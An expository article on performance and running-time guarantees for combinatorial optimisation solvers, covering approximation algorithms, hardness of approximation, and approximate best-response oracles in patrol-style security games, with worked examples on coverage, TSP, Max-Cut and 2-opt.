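# Performance and Running-Time Guarantees for Combinatorial Optimisation Solvers, and the Choice of Approximate Oracles for Solving Games

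## What is a guarantee for a solver, and what is an approximate oracle?

A combinatorial optimisation problem is the task of finding the best object in a finite but usually enormous set, such as the best delivery route, timetable or choice of sites for fire stations. Checking every object can take too long. For example, twenty boxes can be searched in 20! orders, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and a computer that checked a billion orders a second would need 77 years to check them all and find the best. People therefore write solvers, which are programs that find a good object without looking at all of them.

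Some solvers come with a proof of how good their answers are and how long they take, but many widely used ones do not. The lack of a proof may hardly matter to a delivery company, which can compare today's route with last week's. It matters more in game theory, where an outer algorithm repeatedly calls the solver to find one player's best reply to the other, and the quality of the final strategy depends on the quality of those replies.

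### Why some problems are hard

An instance is one fully specified case of a problem. For the problem of finding the shortest tour, a table of distances between forty particular towns is an instance. Computer scientists measure running time by counting operations as a function of the instance's size, n, and keep only the fastest-growing term, so n³ + 20n² counts as n³. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on every instance, the count is at most a constant times some fixed power of n. This is a generous definition of "fast". Gonzalez (2007) points out in *Introduction, Overview, and Notation* that it includes an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ operations, which is too many to run in practice.

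Many practical problems seem to have no polynomial-time algorithm. Gonzalez compares checking a solution to grading an exam. It is easy to check that a given schedule for 10,000 tasks on 20 machines is valid and finishes by a stated time, but finding such a schedule looks much harder. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check in polynomial time, and P is the class of those it can solve in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would give one for every problem in NP. An optimisation problem is NP-hard if its yes-or-no version ("is there a schedule that finishes by time B?") is NP-complete.

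P ≠ NP is still a conjecture, though most researchers believe it. If it is true, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs on the same day of a related statement, VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes it as an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, long regarded as a warm-up for it. Even if P ≠ NP, "NP-hard" does not mean "needs exponential time". The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a precise version of the belief that NP-hard problems need exponential time, and OpenAI's models proved it false, as Moon (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

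Williamson and Shmoys (2011) explain in *An Introduction to Approximation Algorithms* that, if P ≠ NP, no algorithm for an NP-hard problem can find optimal solutions in polynomial time for every instance. A solver must therefore give up at least one of optimality, polynomial running time and coverage of every instance, and solvers differ in which they give up.

Exact solvers always find the optimum, but on some instances they may take too long to be practical. An approximation algorithm may not find the optimum, but it has a proved polynomial running time and a proved bound on how far its answer can be from the optimum on every instance.

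A heuristic is a procedure that people use because it works well in practice, although it has no useful proved bound of this kind. "Always go to the nearest site you haven't visited" is a heuristic. So is simulated annealing, which repeatedly alters a solution and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. Researchers evaluate such methods by experiment. For example, *A survey of the orienteering problem* (2025) reports that one heuristic for a routing problem has solved instances with up to 908 locations. Language models can now design heuristics too, as *PathWise* (2026) discusses.

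A learned solver is a neural network trained, often by reinforcement learning, to build or improve solutions. Li, Wang and Chen (2025) explain the usual design in *Can Reinforcement Learning Solve Asymmetric Combinatorial-Continuous Zero-Sum Games?* The network builds a route one stop at a time, choosing each stop based on the map and its current position. During training, it receives a reward for good complete routes on thousands of example maps, in the hope that it will also find good routes on new maps.

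### Time, quality and certificates

The word "guarantee" refers to several largely unrelated things, and treating them as the same causes a good deal of confusion.

One kind of guarantee bounds a solver's running time. The nearest-site rule has a very good bound of this kind, at most n moves, but it doesn't show whether the route is any good. Another kind bounds the quality of the answer for every input. Checking all the routes guarantees the best one, but its bound on running time is too large to be useful. An approximation algorithm must have useful bounds on both running time and quality.

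A certificate, by contrast, concerns a single instance. Suppose five sites hold prizes of 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3, and a van has fuel for at most two stops, so no route can collect more than 18. If a heuristic returns a route worth 15, that route is within 3 of the optimum and reaches at least 15/18 of it, about 83 per cent. We can conclude this without proving anything about the heuristic or knowing the optimum, which is less than 18 if the sites worth 10 and 8 are too far apart to combine. But the bound of 18 applies only to this map, and the same heuristic may do terribly on another.

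### Ratio and additive error

There are two common ways to state how far an answer can be from the optimum. The approximation ratio, α, is relative. For a maximisation problem it is the fraction of the optimum that the algorithm always reaches, so it is at most 1; for a minimisation problem it is the multiple of the optimum that the algorithm never exceeds. The additive error, ε, is the largest difference between the optimum and the answer, in units of payoff. For a problem where bigger is better and no answer is worth less than zero, they compare like this:

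| Optimum | Worst answer at ratio 0.9 | Worst answer at additive error 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 995 |
| 50 | 45 | 45 |
| 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 0 |

The additive bound is much the stronger of the two when the optimum is large, but it is trivial when the optimum is 4, because an algorithm that returns nothing satisfies it.

Additive error also depends on the units. Gonzalez imagines the same road map priced in two currencies with a large exchange rate between them. Finding a path within 5 units of the cheapest is far harder in the weak currency. Suppose an algorithm is never off by more than c on maps where every cost is a whole number. If we multiply all the costs by c + 1, run the algorithm, and divide the cost of its path by c + 1, the error is at most c/(c + 1), which is less than one. Whole numbers that differ by less than one are equal, so the algorithm can be used to find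 an exact optimum. Gonzalez notes that the same trick works for almost all NP-hard optimisation problems, which is why the theory of approximation algorithms deals mostly in ratios.

Additive error is more useful to game theorists because they often fix the scale of the payoffs in advance. Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky (2017), in *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games*, describe an older method for games with payoffs between 0 and 1, so an ε of 0.05 means a twentieth of the range. They preferred a ratio for their own algorithm. The difference matters later because proofs about solvers tend to bound a ratio, while theorems about games tend to use additive error.

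These guarantees describe the worst case, so the algorithm with the better ratio need not give the better answer. In a small shortest-path example from Gonzalez, algorithm A's path is never longer than twice a quickly computed underestimate of the optimum, and algorithm B's is never longer than 1.5 times the optimum itself. If the underestimate is 5 and the optimum is 8, A's path has length at most 10, while B's may have length 12.

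### A patrol game with three targets

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. For example, suppose a defender has to protect three targets, A, B and C, but has time to patrol only two, so the possible routes are AB, BC and AC. An attacker picks one target without knowing the route. The defender gets 1 if the target is on the route and 0 if it isn't.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
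|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol AB | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Patrol BC | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patrol AC | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A defender who always patrols AB will lose C every time to an attacker who has noticed. The defender can do better with a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over the available choices. Each target is on two of the three routes, so a defender who picks each route with probability 1/3 gets 2/3 on average, whatever the attacker does. The attacker can keep the defender from getting more by hitting each target with probability 1/3, which makes every route worth exactly 2/3.

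Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and a pair of mixed strategies with that property is called an equilibrium. The amount the defender can secure, 2/3, is the value of the game, v. In an ε-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy alone.

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff against a given mixed strategy of the opponent. If the attacker hits A half the time and C half the time, then AB and BC are each worth 1/2 and AC is worth 1, so the best response is AC. An oracle is a subroutine that takes the opponent's mixed strategy as input and returns a best response.

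Best responses can also be used to measure how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. The pair's exploitability is the total the two players could gain by switching to their best responses, and it is 0 at an exact equilibrium. If the defender mixes all three routes equally while the attacker mixes A and C, the defender gets 2/3 and could get 1 by switching to AC, a gain of 1/3. The attacker can't gain by switching, because every target is equally well covered, so the exploitability is 1/3.

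### When the best response is itself a hard problem

Real patrols have the same structure. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) gives a general model of such games, and Los Angeles airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service have used versions of them to schedule patrols. In that model, the defender's best response is always the solution to a combinatorial optimisation problem. Each target's weight is the probability that the attacker hits it times what the defender gains by covering it, and the best response is the feasible patrol with the largest total weight. In the three-target game, the attacker who mixes A and C produces weights of 1/2, 0 and 1/2, and the patrol AC covers all of the weight.

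The difficulty of this problem depends on which patrols are feasible. If the defender has k guards and can send each of them anywhere, as with the airport's checkpoints, the solution is trivial: cover the k targets with the largest weights. The problem is harder for a single patrol car with a limit on distance. With two hundred targets, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose twenty, and a choice is feasible only if a short enough route connects them.

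This is the orienteering problem, which Buchin, Hagedoorn and colleagues (2024) define in *Orienteering (with Time Windows) on Restricted Graph Classes*. Given a network with a starting point, a cost for each link, a profit at each location and a budget, the task is to find the walk that stays within the budget and collects the most profit, counting each location once. The problem is NP-hard because it generalises the travelling salesman problem, and they show that it stays NP-hard even on networks without loops. The best approximation algorithm they cite for general networks guarantees just under half of the optimum. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than about 99.93 per cent. For sites in the plane with straight-line distances, polynomial-time algorithms can come as close to the optimum as one likes.

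An additive bound is also available. *Algorithms and Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic k-TSP* (2019) gives an efficient algorithm that comes within a tiny additive error of the best profit, but its tour can be several times longer than the budget allows, so a patrol car with a fixed shift might not be able to complete it.

Xu proved that, for any fixed set of feasible patrols in these games, the equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time if and only if the defender's best response can. Finding the equilibrium some other way therefore does not avoid the difficulty of the best-response problem. The hard part is finding the right routes, because with n targets some optimal strategy mixes at most n + 1 of them. *Contested Route Planning* (2025) makes a similar observation about games on real road networks and uses it to justify the double oracle algorithm, which starts from a few routes and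 keeps adding best responses.

Some researchers use an exact oracle despite the computation it requires. *GUARD* (2025), a set of benchmark games, computes the defender's best response with a mixed-integer program, an exact method with no polynomial bound on its running time. On large maps, researchers usually use an approximate oracle, which returns a good response that may not be the best. Hellerstein and colleagues require the response to always be within a factor α of the best, while Li and colleagues require it to always be within an additive error ε of the best. A heuristic or a trained network comes with no proof that it meets either definition for any useful α or ε.

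The three-target game shows how a weak solver can make an outer algorithm stop too early. Suppose the algorithm has so far found only the routes AB and BC. The defender does best to mix them equally, the attacker responds by mixing A and C equally, and the defender gets 1/2. An exact oracle would now return AC, worth 1, and the algorithm would go on to find the true value of 2/3. A weak solver might return AB instead, which is worth only 1/2, so the algorithm would see no improvement and stop at a value of 1/2. If it also used the weak solver to measure exploitability, it would get 0, which indicates an exact equilibrium, instead of the correct 1/2.

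The missing route is easy to spot with three targets, but nobody can spot it with two hundred. Li and colleagues train a network to play the patrol game with a distance limit, but their proof of a bound on total running time assumes an approximation algorithm, because they know of no such analysis for heuristics or reinforcement learning. What, then, can we say about an equilibrium computed with a solver that has no proven guarantees?

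## How do approximation algorithms earn their guarantees, and where do the guarantees end?

In the van example above, we judged a route worth 15 against an upper bound of 18, without knowing the optimum. The proof behind an approximation algorithm makes the same kind of comparison for every instance at once. For a maximisation problem, we choose a quantity U that is never smaller than the optimum and show that the algorithm's answer is always at least αU, and therefore at least α times the optimum. For a minimisation problem, we need a quantity that is never larger than the optimum.

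A city wants to post guards at junctions so that every street has a guard at one end or both, using as few guards as possible. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. Suppose the city repeatedly picks a street with no guard at either end and posts guards at both, until every street has a guard. The streets it picked share no junctions, so any valid plan needs a separate guard for each of them. The city posted two guards for each, so it used at most twice the minimum number.

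### Greedy coverage

Suppose a defender can install k cameras, each possible position covers a known group of targets, and the defender wants to cover as many targets as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, which is also NP-hard. The greedy algorithm places the cameras one at a time, always choosing the position that covers the most new targets.

Let OPT be the number of targets that the best k positions cover, and let Cᵢ be the number that the greedy algorithm has covered after placing i cameras. The greedy algorithm has still missed at least OPT − Cᵢ of the targets that the best positions cover. Together, the k best positions cover all of these missed targets, so one of them would add at least (OPT − Cᵢ)/k targets. The greedy algorithm always picks the position that adds the most targets, so its next camera adds at least that many.

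Each camera therefore reduces the shortfall, OPT − Cᵢ, to at most 1 − 1/k of its previous value. The shortfall starts at OPT, so after k cameras it is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ × OPT. The factor (1 − 1/k)ᵏ is 1/4 for two cameras and 8/27 for three, and it rises towards 1/e, about 0.368, without reaching it. The greedy algorithm thus covers at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, or about 63.2 per cent.

The bound for two cameras is tight. Suppose eight targets stand in a row and three camera positions overlook targets 1–4, 5–8 and 3–6. Each position covers four targets, so the greedy algorithm may choose the third position first. Either of the others then adds only two targets, for a total of six, whereas the first two positions together cover all eight.

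The proof also works if some targets are worth more than others, so the greedy algorithm can serve as an approximate oracle for a defender who places cameras. The proof requires diminishing returns (a position never adds more later than it would have added earlier) and the freedom to choose any position at any step. A patrol car lacks that freedom because the most valuable next site may be on the far side of the city, and driving there could use up the whole budget. Orienteering therefore needs different algorithms with different proofs.

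### Christofides' algorithm

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour that visits every town and returns to the start. In its metric version, going directly from one town to another is never longer than going through a third. Nicos Christofides and, independently, Anatoliy Serdyukov found a 3/2-approximation for this version in the 1970s. It works as follows:

1. Find the cheapest set of roads that connects all the towns, called a minimum spanning tree. If we delete one road from the optimal tour, what remains still connects all the towns, so the tree costs at most OPT.
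2. Find the towns where an odd number of the tree's roads meet. There is an even number of such towns, because every road has two ends. Pair them up as cheaply as possible and add a direct road between the towns in each pair.
3. An even number of roads now meets at every town, so there is a closed walk that uses each road exactly once. Follow it, but skip any town already visited. Skipping never makes the walk longer, because direct trips are never longer than detours.

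The shortest pairing has length at most OPT/2. Following the optimal tour but stopping only at the odd towns gives a circuit of length at most OPT with an even number of legs. Taking alternate legs splits this circuit into two pairings of the odd towns. Their combined length is at most OPT, so the shorter one is at most OPT/2, and the shortest possible pairing can't be longer than that. Adding the tree gives at most 3/2 × OPT. Both the tree and the pairing can be found in polynomial time, so the whole procedure runs in polynomial time.

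Nobody improved on 3/2 for general metric distances until a few years ago, and the improvement is tiny. Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel (2026), in *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings*, put the best ratio as of November 2026 at 3/2 minus about 10⁻³⁴. Even so, the improvement proves that 3/2 isn't the best ratio an approximation algorithm can guarantee.

The newer work uses a lower bound called the subtour relaxation. It assigns each road a number instead of choosing roads outright, and requires the numbers on the roads leaving any group of towns to add up to at least 2. Every real tour meets this requirement because it must enter and leave each group. The smallest possible total, with each road's length multiplied by its number, is therefore never more than the length of the best tour. A computer can find this minimum in polynomial time. A long-standing conjecture, which Gupta and colleagues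 list as still open, holds that the best tour is never longer than 4/3 of this bound.

A proof of the conjecture would give a polynomial-time estimate of the optimal tour's *length* to within a factor of 4/3, as *Metric TSP subtour-LP integrality-gap constant* notes, but it might not give an efficient way to find a tour that short. *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP* (Jin, Klein and Williamson, 2026) cites instances on which the algorithm that first beat 3/2 does no better than 11/8, which is worse than 4/3.

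Extra structure helps much more. Suppose a delivery round includes time spent at each customer as well as driving time. A detour through a third customer then always takes longer than the direct trip, so there is some β below 1 such that a direct trip never takes more than β times as long as a detour. *Improved Approximation and Hardness Bounds for β-TSP* (Liu, Spalding-Jamieson and Zheng, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes two tours for such instances and keeps the shorter. Let S be the sum, over all customers, of the trip time to the nearest other customer. If β is 3/4, the first tour takes at most 1.5 × OPT − 0.25 × S, and the second at most 0.8 × OPT + 0.6 × S. The first bound improves as S grows and the second worsens, so the worst case is where they are equal. There, S is about 0.82 × OPT and both bounds are about 1.29 × OPT. The previous best ratio for this β was about 1.42.

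### Goemans and Williamson's algorithm for Max-Cut

The Max-Cut problem is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. If we assign each node to a group by tossing a coin, each link has a 1/2 chance of joining the two groups, so on average we cut (separate the ends of) half of all the links. That is at least half of the optimum, because no division can cut more than all of them.

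To prove a better ratio, we need a tighter upper bound on the number of links the best division can cut than the total number of links. In a large network where every pair of nodes is linked, even the best division cuts only slightly more than half the links, so no algorithm could guarantee much more than half of the total.

Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a better bound in the 1990s. They gave each node i a number xᵢ, which is +1 in one group and −1 in the other. The link between i and j then contributes (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2, which is 1 if it crosses and 0 if it doesn't. Maximising the sum over all links is the original problem, which is still NP-hard. They then replaced each number with an arrow of length 1 that may point in any direction in a space of many dimensions, and replaced the product xᵢxⱼ with the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The result is a semidefinite program,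 which a computer can solve in polynomial time to any desired accuracy. Any division of the nodes can still be represented by pointing all the arrows of one group one way and those of the other group the opposite way, so the program's maximum is never below the true optimum.

To turn the arrows back into two groups, the algorithm cuts the space in half with a random flat boundary through the origin and puts the nodes on each side into one group. Consider a link whose arrows are at an angle θ. In the plane that contains both arrows, the boundary appears as a line in a uniformly random direction, and it separates the arrows with probability θ/π. The same link contributed (1 − cos θ)/2 to the semidefinite program. So the algorithm keeps, on average, at least this fraction of each link's contribution:

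α = the minimum over θ of (θ/π) ÷ ((1 − cos θ)/2) ≈ 0.878

The ratio of the chance of crossing to the contribution is smallest at an angle of about 134 degrees, where the chance is about 0.742 and the contribution about 0.845. Each link therefore adds, on average, at least 0.878 times its contribution to the cut. The expected cut is then at least 0.878 times the program's maximum, and so at least 0.878 times the optimum.

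In a ring of five nodes, the best division cuts four of the five links. The semidefinite program can put neighbouring arrows 144 degrees apart, so that each link contributes about 0.905 and the total is 4.52. The random boundary separates each neighbouring pair with probability 144/180 = 0.8, so it cuts four links on average, which is the optimum. The algorithm often does better than its guarantee, as it does here.

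The guarantee also improves when no node has many links. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that shifts each node slightly towards one side of the boundary, based on its neighbours. If each node has at most d links, this adds roughly 1/d to the ratio, ignoring logarithmic factors.

### How to prove that a better ratio is out of reach

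A theorem that rules out a better ratio has to cover algorithms that nobody has thought of yet. The usual method is to show that any polynomial-time algorithm with a better ratio could be used to solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. If P ≠ NP, no such algorithm exists, whether it is a hand-written program or a trained network.

An ordinary proof of NP-hardness isn't enough to rule out approximation. It might translate a logical formula into a map on which the shortest tour is 1,000 kilometres if the formula has a solution and 1,001 kilometres if it doesn't. An exact solver could tell the two cases apart, but a solver that is off by one per cent could not. The translation must therefore create a gap between the two cases that is wider than the solver's error.

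It is easy to prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant ratio for the travelling salesman problem with arbitrary distances, unless P = NP. It is NP-complete to decide whether a road network with n towns has a tour that visits each town once and uses only existing roads. To rule out a ratio of 1,000, we can give every existing road length 1 and every missing road length 1,000n. If such a tour exists, the shortest tour has length n, and the algorithm must return one no longer than 1,000n. If not, every tour uses a missing road and is longer than 1,000n. The length of the returned tour would therefore show whether the network has a tour that uses only existing roads. The same argument works for any other constant. It doesn't work for metric distances, because a missing road can't be longer than a detour along existing ones.

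For most problems, the gap is much harder to create. The starting point is the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem of the 1990s. One version is about logical formulas made of many small conditions, called clauses. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true at once from formulas in which at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, can be. Any proposed solution to a formula of the second kind breaks at least a fixed fraction of the clauses, so a checker who looks at a few random clauses will probably find a broken one.

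Later work widened the gap, which Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026) describe in terms of the label cover problem in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness*. In this problem, each node of a network receives a label from a fixed list, and each link allows only certain pairs of labels at its ends. For any ε > 0, a long enough list of labels makes it NP-hard to distinguish networks where some labelling satisfies every link from networks where no labelling satisfies more than a fraction ε of the links.

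In 1998 Uriel Feige used a gap of this kind to show that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for coverage can improve on the greedy algorithm's guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or 63.2 per cent, by any fixed amount. His reduction turns an instance with a good labelling into a coverage problem where k sets cover everything without overlap. If there is no good labelling, the sets overlap as if chosen at random. Each one covers about 1/k of what the others have missed, so k of them cover about 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the total, the same expression as in the proof for the greedy algorithm.

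For some problems, random guessing gives essentially the best guarantee that any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve, unless P = NP. One example is satisfying as many equations as possible in a list where each equation states whether the sum of three 0-or-1 variables is even or odd. Random values satisfy half of the equations on average. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish lists where almost all the equations can be satisfied at once from lists where barely more than half can.

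Liu and colleagues start their own hardness proof from Håstad's gap, and the proof shows how much a gap can shrink along the way. They translate the equations into a map with N towns where every distance is 1 or 2, so a tour's length is N plus the number of 2s it uses. Each broken equation adds an extra 2. But a variable appears in many equations, so the map needs a separate copy of it for each one, and more towns to make the copies agree. These towns add the same length however many equations are broken, so a gap of half the equations shrinks to 5/2634 of the tour, or about 0.2 per cent.

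The results for the travelling salesman problem, which come from Liu and colleagues and from Gupta and colleagues, therefore leave a wide range undecided:

| Distances | Ratio that an algorithm guarantees | Ratios that are NP-hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | No constant | Every constant |
| Metric | 3/2 − 10⁻³⁴ | Below 123/122 |
| Number of links along a network | 89/64 ≈ 1.39 | Below 1153/1152 |
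| Always 1 or 2 | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 | Below 2639/2634 |
| Straight lines in the plane | Anything above 1 | Exactly 1 |

Later papers have slightly raised the lower bound of 123/122 for the metric case, but it is still only about one per cent above 1. The best ratio that a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee lies between that bound and 3/2, but nobody knows where.

### The Unique Games theorem

Max-Cut and vertex cover had a similar undecided range for decades. For Max-Cut, the algorithm guarantees a ratio of 0.878, but researchers could prove NP-hardness only for ratios above 16/17, about 0.941. For vertex cover, the algorithm guarantees a ratio of 2, but researchers could prove NP-hardness only below √2, about 1.41.

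In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that would close both. A unique game is a label cover problem in which each label at one end of a link allows exactly one label at the other end. If some labelling satisfies every link, it is easy to find one by trying each label on one node and following the links, since each choice forces every other label. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes hard if a few links may fail. Under the conjecture, for any ε, with enough labels, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where some labelling satisfies at least 1 − ε of the links from networks where none satisfies more than ε.

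Khot and three colleagues then showed that, if the conjecture is true, 0.878 is optimal for Max-Cut. Their reduction produces networks where the best division cuts either about 84.5 per cent of the links or about 74.2 per cent, and it is hard to tell which. These percentages are, respectively, a link's contribution and its probability of crossing the random boundary at the algorithm's worst angle, and their ratio is 0.878.

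Prasad Raghavendra extended this to all constraint satisfaction problems, where each constraint involves only a few variables and the aim is to satisfy as many constraints as possible. If the conjecture is true, a standard semidefinite program followed by a suitable rounding step achieves the best possible ratio for every such problem.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, and one of them proves the conjecture. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a guide to the release, describes the result as a polynomial-time translation of logical formulas into unique games with the required gap. A computer has checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that almost nobody had yet understood any of the released proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz told him that the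 proof of this conjecture "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test".

These limits used to depend on the conjecture and now need only P ≠ NP:

| Problem | Best guaranteed ratio | NP-hardness before October 2026 | NP-hardness now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut | 0.878 | Above 16/17 ≈ 0.941 | Above 0.878 |
| Vertex cover | 2 | Below √2 ≈ 1.41 | Below 2 |
| Constraint satisfaction problems | The semidefinite ratio | Varied by problem | Anything better than the semidefinite ratio |

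The first two rows don't even depend on the Unique Games proof, because the same release contains direct proofs for Max-Cut and vertex cover.

Many papers, including some from the same month, still give the older position. Fei and colleagues list 16/17 and √2 as the best NP-hardness results. Buhai and colleagues assume the conjecture to show that their 1/d improvement is nearly optimal, and mention OpenAI's proof in a footnote.

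The theorem's gap is between satisfying almost all links and almost none, so it doesn't help with problems in which a perfect solution is guaranteed to exist. Fei and colleagues proved a related result for networks that have a perfect labelling. One consequence is that, even if a network can be coloured with three colours so that linked nodes always differ, finding such a colouring with any fixed number of colours is NP-hard.

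The theorem also doesn't apply directly to routing problems, because the requirement that a route form a single connected tour involves all the towns at once, rather than a few variables. None of the theoretical computer science titles in *OpenAI Math* concerns the travelling salesman, and the bounds Gupta and colleagues gave a month later still leave the wide range in the first table.

### What is left of the lower bounds on running time

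Researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's models have since refuted, to prove how long an algorithm for an NP-hard problem must take. The hypothesis states that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a formula whose clauses have three variables each, needs time exponential in the number of variables, n. A day after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation, also formalised in Lean, with an algorithm that takes time 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n.

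A lower bound proved under the hypothesis is therefore no longer evidence of how much time the problem needs, although the conditional theorem is still valid. Some of these bounds may be true for other reasons, and others may be false. The limits on ratios in both tables are unaffected, because they depend only on P ≠ NP.

Practical solvers are unaffected too. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Lance Fortnow predicted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical solvers for logical formulas already use. Only a proof that P = NP would remove every limit in the two tables, since a polynomial-time algorithm could then find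 the optimum in each case.

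## What has been proved about heuristics, and why is it so little?

The 2-opt heuristic is one of the oldest for the travelling salesman problem. It starts from any tour, removes two legs and reconnects the pieces in the only other way that gives a single tour. It keeps the new tour if it is shorter, and repeats until no such swap shortens the tour. A more general version, k-opt, exchanges up to k legs at a time.

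Suppose four towns stand at the corners of a rectangle 4 km wide and 3 km high, so that each diagonal is 5 km. A tour that uses both diagonals and both short sides is 16 km long. Replacing the diagonals with the two long sides gives the 14 km tour around the edge. Any further swap gives a tour of 16 or 18 km, so 2-opt stops, having found the shortest tour. A tour that no single swap improves is called a local optimum, and on larger maps 2-opt may stop at one even though a much shorter tour exists.

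To judge 2-opt, we need to know how many swaps it makes before it stops and how long its tour can then be. Researchers have proved that, in the worst case, it can make a very large number of swaps and that its final tour can be much longer than the shortest one.

### The number of swaps

Every swap shortens the tour and there are finitely many tours, so 2-opt must eventually stop. Each swap is also quick to find, since a tour of 200 towns allows only 19,700 of them. But the number of swaps 2-opt makes can grow exponentially with the number of towns. Englert, Röglin and Vöcking (2023), in *Worst Case and Probabilistic Analysis of the 2-Opt Algorithm for the TSP*, place 16m towns in the plane so that 2-opt can make 2ᵐ⁺⁴ − 22 swaps before it stops. With 960 towns that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ swaps, which would take more than 580 years at a billion a second.

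Their map works like a counter. The towns form a chain of small groups, each of which can be in state 0 or state 1. Each time improving swaps take a group from 0 to 1, they also reset the next group to 0 twice. The next group therefore changes twice as often, the one after that four times as often, and so on.

This shows only that 2-opt can be slow if it chooses badly among the available swaps. A better rule, such as always taking the swap that saves most, might avoid the long runs. In 1989 Mark Krentel showed that no rule can avoid them for k-opt if k is large enough, and his construction needs k to be at least 14,208. *The k-Opt algorithm for the Traveling Salesman Problem has exponential running time* (2024) lowered this threshold to 5, and Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy (2025), in *A Near-Complete Resolution of the Exponential-Time Complexity of k-opt*, extended the result to 3 and 4. The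 2-opt case was harder because a 2-opt swap can only reverse a stretch of the tour, whereas 3-opt can move a stretch somewhere else. Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy (2026), in *Closing All-Exp Gaps in Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, built maps and starting tours from which 2-opt needs exponentially many swaps whichever ones it chooses.

The result also holds for metric distances, but is less alarming there. Adding a large enough constant to all distances makes them metric. Every tour has the same number of legs, so all tours grow by the same amount. Each swap then shortens the tour by exactly as much as before, so 2-opt still takes exponentially long to reach a local optimum. But if the constant is a hundred times the largest original distance, any tour, including the one 2-opt starts from, is at most one per cent longer than the shortest.

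Some other method might find a local optimum without making all the swaps. Computer scientists study this possibility using a class of problems called PLS (polynomial local search). A problem is in PLS if a computer can, in polynomial time, produce a solution, compute its value, and either find a better neighbouring solution or confirm that there is none. A polynomial-time method for finding local optima in any one PLS-complete problem would yield such a method for every problem in PLS. Most researchers believe no such method exists, as *The Complexity of Finding Local Optima in Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes.

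Krentel also claimed that k-opt is PLS-complete for very large k, but his proof had a substantial gap. *On the PLS-Completeness of k-Opt Local Search for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy, 2026) gave the first rigorous proof, for k ≥ 15. The proof doesn't cover 2-opt or 3-opt, so for those we know that local search can take very many steps to reach a local optimum, but we don't know whether every other way of finding one is also slow.

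### The length of the final tour

Four villages, North, East, South and West, stand at the corners of a square, and a 1 km road runs along each side. Each village has two houses side by side. A van that has to visit all eight houses can drive round the square once, a distance of 4 km.

Suppose instead that the van visits North, East, North, West, South, East, South and West and then returns to North, calling at one house each time. It drives every road once in each direction, so the tour is 8 km long, twice the optimum. No 2-opt swap improves this tour. A swap removes two legs of 1 km, so it helps only if the two new legs total less than 2 km. One new leg joins the places where the old legs began, and the other joins the places where they ended. Since all the distances are 0, 1 or 2 km, one of the new legs must have length 0, which means the old legs began in the same village or ended in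 the same village. They can't have done both, because the van never drives the same road twice in the same direction. The other new leg therefore joins two different villages that are both 1 km from the shared one. Those villages are opposite each other and 2 km apart, so the swap saves nothing.

*The Approximation Ratio of the 2-Opt Heuristic for the Metric Traveling Salesman* (Hougardy, Zaiser and Zhong, 2019) constructs the family that includes this example. With n houses, the bad tour is √(n/2) times as long as the best one, so the factor is 2 for eight houses and 10 for two hundred.

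They also proved that, for metric distances, a 2-opt tour is never more than √(n/2) times as long as the optimal tour. We can rescale the distances so that the optimal tour has length 1, and bend that tour into a circle. We then draw a square whose horizontal and vertical coordinates are both positions on this circle. For each leg of the 2-opt tour, from u to v, with length c, we draw a diamond centred on the position of u across and the position of v up, extending c in each direction. Its area is 2c². If two diamonds overlapped, the starts of the two legs and their ends would be close enough together that a 2-opt swap of those legs would shorten the tour. No such swap does, so the diamonds don't overlap, and their total area is at most 1, the area of the square. The squared lengths of the n legs therefore add up to at most 1/2, which means their lengths add up to at most √(n/2).

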